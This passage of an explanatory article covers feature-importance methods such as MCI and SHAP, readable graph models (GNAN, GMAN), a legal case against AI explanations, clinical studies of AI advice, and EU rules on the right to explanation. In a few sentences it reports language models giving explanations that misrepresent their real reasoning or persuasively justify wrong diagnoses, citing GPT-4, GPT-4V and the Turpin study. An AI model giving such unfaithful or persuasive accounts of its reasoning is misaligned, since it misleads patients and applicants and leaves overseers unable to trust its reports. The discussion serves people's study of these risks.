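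*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, tested duplication on six public datasets by adding three copies of the top feature. In data on 303 people tested for heart disease, the copied feature no longer ranked first under the Shapley value but still did under MCI. In four of the six datasets, it stayed first under both methods because its lead was large enough.

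### The cost of the search

Finding a feature's largest gain exactly means checking every set of other features. With 50 genes, there are about 563 trillion such sets for each gene, and each value of ν requires training a model. For the breast cancer data, Catav and colleagues instead drew 32,768 random orders of the genes and kept each gene's largest gain across them. If the values of ν are exact, this gain is a lower bound on the true maximum.

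Fewer models are needed if genes act together only in small groups. If no gene adds more to a large set than it does to some set of at most three others, 251,176 models are enough for all 50 genes. The search can also stop early, once the largest gain found so far exceeds any gain still possible with bigger sets.

Limited data cause a separate problem, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be one that is too high by chance. The paper proves that the scores become accurate with enough patients, but its guarantee requires more than 10,000 patients to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 50 features. Such guarantees usually overstate how many patients are needed, but the breast cancer data had only 571.

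### Where the scores conflict

Taking the largest gain can also give importance to a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) give an example in which smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. The data include gum chewing and earache but not smoking. Earache alone carries no information about cancer. But someone who chews gum without an earache is more likely to smoke, so earache improves a prediction that already uses gum chewing, which gives earache an MCI score above zero.

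Janssen, Guan and Robeva reject the marginal contribution axiom for this kind of reason in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022). Their alternative gives no importance to a feature that only helps remove noise from another feature, unless it has its own causal connection to the outcome. This suits a biologist looking for causes, but earache does belong on the list for someone who only wants to know which measurements help predict cancer.

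Harel and colleagues found a deeper problem in how scores for individuals relate to scores for everyone. It would be strange if age were crucial to a lender's model overall but irrelevant for every applicant. They therefore require that the overall value of each set of features be the average of its values for individuals, and that each feature's overall importance be the average of its individual importances. They prove that these two requirements conflict with the axioms of MCI.

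| Features available | Value for patient A | Value for patient B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For patient A, the first feature adds the most when the second is already available, a gain of 2 − 1 = 1. For patient B, it adds the most alone, also a gain of 1. Its average individual importance is therefore 1. In the column of averages, however, it adds 0.5 with or without the second feature, so its overall importance is 0.5. The two figures differ because the best context is not the same for both patients. The Shapley value averages over contexts, so it passes this test.

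SHAP leads to a different conflict. Harel and colleagues require that if a model predicts perfectly, each feature should be as important to the model as it is in the data. Suppose the data include height in both centimetres and inches, and height determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only centimetres and another uses only inches. SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature that a model doesn't use, so inches score zero in the first model and centimetres score zero in the second. If the scores for the data must match those for both models, both features score zero in the data, even though either one predicts the outcome perfectly.

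Harel and colleagues do not present their requirements as the only possible ones, and they conclude that people should use importance scores with caution. The easiest requirement to give up is probably the match between model and data, since Catav and colleagues had already argued that explaining a model and explaining the data are separate questions. Without that requirement, a SHAP chart for a hospital's model is evidence about the model, and a low score is no reason to think that a measurement is unrelated to the disease.

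### Models that people can read

Another approach is to build a model simple enough for a person to read directly. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. One curve might show how risk changes with age and another how it changes with blood pressure. The effect of age is the same at every blood pressure, so the curves describe the model completely.

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended this idea to graphs, such as molecules, in which atoms are the points and bonds are the links. Their model, GNAN, learns a function f for each feature and one further function ρ for distance. If atom j is d links away from atom i, and m atoms lie at that distance from i, then the contribution of feature k of atom j to atom i is

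f_k(value of feature k at atom j) × ρ(1/(1 + d)) / m.

For example, if an atom has two neighbours and one of them is calcium, the calcium feature contributes f_calcium(1) × ρ(1/2) / 2. The model adds up all such contributions to make its prediction.

One test was to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The only features were 14 types of atom, so a single figure could show the whole model, which consisted of one number for each type, the distance curve and a constant. Calcium, sodium and lithium raised the prediction, while nitrogen and phosphorus lowered it slightly. A chemist who knew that calcium has the opposite effect could spot and correct the mistake. The model was 72.2% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the best black-box model.

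GNAN came first or second in nine of 13 tasks. Its largest accuracy gap was on another set of chemical compounds, where it reached 76.9% and the best rival reached 80.5%. It is also harder to read when there are many features. A model that sorted diabetes research papers into three types used 500 words as features and had a separate curve for each word and type, 1,500 in all. A readable model also shows only what the model itself uses. If it were given height in both centimetres and inches, it could still use only one of them.

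*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to patients' records over time. Hospitals take blood tests at irregular intervals, and the usual methods fill the gaps with estimates, which can distort the pattern. The new model, GMAN, instead treats each kind of test as a chain of measurements linked by the time between them. The team includes researchers from a centre at Aalborg University in Denmark that works on predicting inflammatory bowel disease.

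GMAN also relaxes the rule that contributions must be added, because sums can't express some combinations. Suppose risk is high only when a patient has exactly one of two conditions. An additive model would have to score patients with neither condition and patients with both below some threshold t, so those two scores would sum to less than 2t. It would have to score patients with only the first condition and patients with only the second above t, so those two scores would sum to more than 2t. But both sums add the same four numbers, so they must be equal, and no additive model can meet both requirements. GMAN lets users choose groups of tests that the model may combine freely. Users can see how much each measurement from a test outside these groups contributed to the prediction, but they see only the total contribution of each group.

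Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested GMAN on records of 11,988 patients' first 48 hours in intensive care. It predicted which patients would die in hospital with an AUC of 0.766, averaged over three training runs, compared with 0.725 for the best of nine other methods. They describe it as work in progress.

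## The argument against relying on AI explanations

A hospital or bank that uses a black-box model often adds a second program to explain the model's outputs. Such methods, including SHAP, are known as explainable AI (XAI). In two papers with the legal scholars Hofit Wasserman Rozen and Niva Elkin-Koren of Tel Aviv University, Gilad-Bachrach has argued that these explanations mostly fail the people who receive them and can even harm them. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) presents the argument briefly to machine learning researchers. *Lost in Translation* (2023) develops it at length for lawyers, and appeared in the Cardozo Arts & Entertainment Law Journal in 2024.

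### The right to explanation

The right to explanation is a person's right to ask why an algorithm made a particular decision about them. Discussions of it usually start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, although lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR contains this right. In the United States, a 1970 law on credit reports gave people similar rights, and the White House later included explanations in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

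Regulators took the idea from existing law, which often requires judges, officials and doctors to give reasons. Those reasons may only explain a decision, or they may also justify it. A company that dismisses staff explains the decision by saying it no longer needs them. If it adds that a recession has cut demand for its products, it also gives people grounds to accept the dismissals. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues call both reason-giving and identify four functions it serves in law: improving decisions, supporting due process, respecting people's agency and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that XAI is inadequate for all of these except strengthening authority.

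### What machines leave out

A judge who has to write an opinion works more slowly, and may find that they cannot defend in writing the ruling they first favoured. They also know that colleagues, an appeal court and the public may read the opinion. Juries, by contrast, usually give no reasons. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors suggest that the law tolerates this because it restrains jurors in another way, by making them deliberate until they agree. They infer that giving reasons is mainly a way to restrain human judgement.

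The model calculates a patient's risk before SHAP calculates scores for the features, so the explanation does not change the risk calculation. Explanations might still influence the people who build or run the model, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect this effect to be small and say that it needs more research.

Due process means that nobody loses an important right without notice and a chance to be heard. Someone who knows why a bank refused them a loan can correct a wrong figure, judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and give a court something to review. They need the real reasons, in a form they can understand. According to the two papers, XAI provides only a clue to those reasons. Some methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and others report which inputs would have to change to produce a different output. An expert then has to work out what really happened,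 and few loan applicants could understand a SHAP chart without help.

A lender can also choose among explanations. Suppose a rejected applicant would have got the loan with €300 more in monthly income, or with the same income and a different postcode. Both explanations are true of the model, but only the one about the postcode hints at discrimination, and the lender can send the one about income instead. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research showing that, in some cases, a decision maker can find a statistically defensible explanation for any decision. A human loan officer can also give a convenient reason instead of the real one, but a court can question the officer.

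The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen call such explanations insincere, according to Nicholson Price's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. An explanation simple enough to understand can't fully describe a model that is too complex to understand. The reason it gives is plausible but may not be the actual one, so a prisoner who is denied parole and acts on that reason could change the wrong thing.

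Giving reasons also shows people respect by treating them as able to judge a decision for themselves, which is one reason supreme courts explain rulings that nobody can appeal. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors doubt that a machine's output can show this respect, since a machine doesn't acknowledge anyone, but they leave the philosophical question open. This is the least developed part of their case. The bank chose the model, and its staff can show respect by finding out why the model rejected the applicant and explaining this to the applicant. Whether a machine can respect anyone matters less than whether the bank can and will do this.

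### Unearned trust

Reasons make people more willing to accept a decision. When a court gives reasons, it also takes on obligations, because others can criticise its reasoning and expect it to decide similar cases the same way. The main danger the two papers describe is that an XAI explanation can win the same acceptance without committing anyone to anything. XAI also serves only part of the authority function because, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say, such an explanation can't act as a rule or guide later cases.

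They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with a justification that contained no information. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 writes coherent explanations even for wrong or nonsensical answers. They worry about the direction of research, too. Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach's 2017 review of several decades of work on explanations found that interest in showing how systems work had levelled off or fallen, while interest in increasing users' trust and persuading them had grown sharply.

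Babic and Cohen expect the opposite problem, that people who compare their explanations will notice that the same system seems to have applied different rules to each of them, and will stop trusting it. Both predictions could be right in different settings, since a patient alone with a phone app has nobody to compare explanations with.

### When a doctor still decides

Much of the legal argument assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision maker. But in medicine a physician often still makes the final diagnosis, so an explanation could improve the decision by helping the physician notice when the model is wrong.

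In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

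| | Little or no explanation | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was right or wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning gave a statistically significant improvement over no AI, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. It did so compared with the ranked list, which radiologists usually followed even when its first choice was wrong. But radiologists who saw little or no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the full reasoning.

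Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. However, when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit.

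Lay people responded differently in a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from an AI system, which was right about ten and wrong about two. The advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of advice.

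| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations were most helpful when the AI was right and most harmful when it was wrong. When the AI was right, people followed even explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

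This is close to the danger described in the two legal papers, yet the explanations still raised overall accuracy. If the effects in the table stayed the same, adding a language model's explanation would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. But some errors matter more than others. Someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may not see a doctor at all, whereas the opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary visit.

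Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in photographs of many different skin conditions. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice did almost no harm. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the published version, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the 2025 version, physicians who saw only the prediction were about eight points ahead of those who also saw a language model's explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

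Xu and colleagues say the physicians resisted wrong advice because of their expertise. The difficulty of the task may explain some of this resistance, because people who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The claim about expertise has some support from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more. Some physicians, however, gave correct answers only when the AI was right. Among physicians who saw a language model's explanation, the share who did this was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis.

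For this reason, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would make them think the case through first, much as having to write an opinion does for a judge. The evidence on timing is mixed, though. In Xu and colleagues' own study, whether clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own made no difference to final accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice helped physicians much more when it came early.

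Specialists can gain from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. A blanket case against explanations in medicine therefore goes too far. The danger is greatest for patients who use these systems without a doctor.

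### Models that reason before they answer

In the dermatology study, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote an explanation supporting it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's features as signs of cancer. In the radiology study's step-by-step format, by contrast, GPT-4 worked through its reasoning to reach a diagnosis.

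When a language model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning helps determine the answer, because the model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on everything before it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that prediction algorithms "currently" make no use of the explanations generated for them. This is still true of a risk score with a SHAP chart attached, but not of the leading language models, which now reason in writing before they answer.

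Such reasoning may have some of the benefits that giving reasons has for a judge. Writing an argument down can expose a gap in it, and a model may also reach a better answer by working through the steps. One extra correct case out of 20 is too small a gain to show this, but Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning improved models' performance on complex tasks. Written reasoning does not reproduce the pressure a judge feels from colleagues and appeal courts.

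Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, who showed that a language model's step-by-step reasoning can systematically misrepresent the real reason for its prediction. So even where reasoning improves a model's decisions, a person who wants to challenge one can't assume the text gives the true reasons.

### Alternatives and the law

In 2023, Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors admitted that their case against explainability did not yet offer an alternative. *Lost in Translation* makes some proposals in its section "A Path Forward". Wasserman Rozen and colleagues want regulators to treat XAI as a set of technical methods, not as a legal right, and to look beyond it, for example by examining a system's data and development directly. They do not recommend abandoning XAI, which engineers use to find faults in their models. They would teach the public about manipulative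 explanations, much as people now learn about cybersecurity. They also ask researchers to keep looking for ways XAI could serve the original purposes of reason-giving.

Inspecting a lender's model could reveal that it treats one postcode unfairly, but it would do little for an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt. That applicant may never discover the mistake without an explanation, which is a good reason to keep the right to one.

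Babic and Cohen propose using models that people can read, like those Gilad-Bachrach has helped develop, wherever fair procedure requires the real reasons for a decision. In other areas, including much of medicine, they think it may be worth giving up some understanding for better performance.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the GDPR entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their data. An account of how different data would have changed the result may be sufficient, but a complex formula is not. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh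 the two sides' interests.

The ruling confirms that the right exists for automated decisions of this kind. It also sets a standard that will be hard for many XAI methods to meet, because a simplified model built afterwards may not show which principles the original applied. The ruling doesn't fully prevent a lender from mentioning income and leaving out the postcode, since a statement about income could also describe how different data would have changed the result.

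Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right for people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty therefore falls on an organisation, which has a reputation to protect and can face a legal challenge. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems. Diagnostic software mostly falls outside Article 86 because the Act treats it as a medical device, so patients who want to know the reasons for a diagnosis will usually have to ask their doctor.
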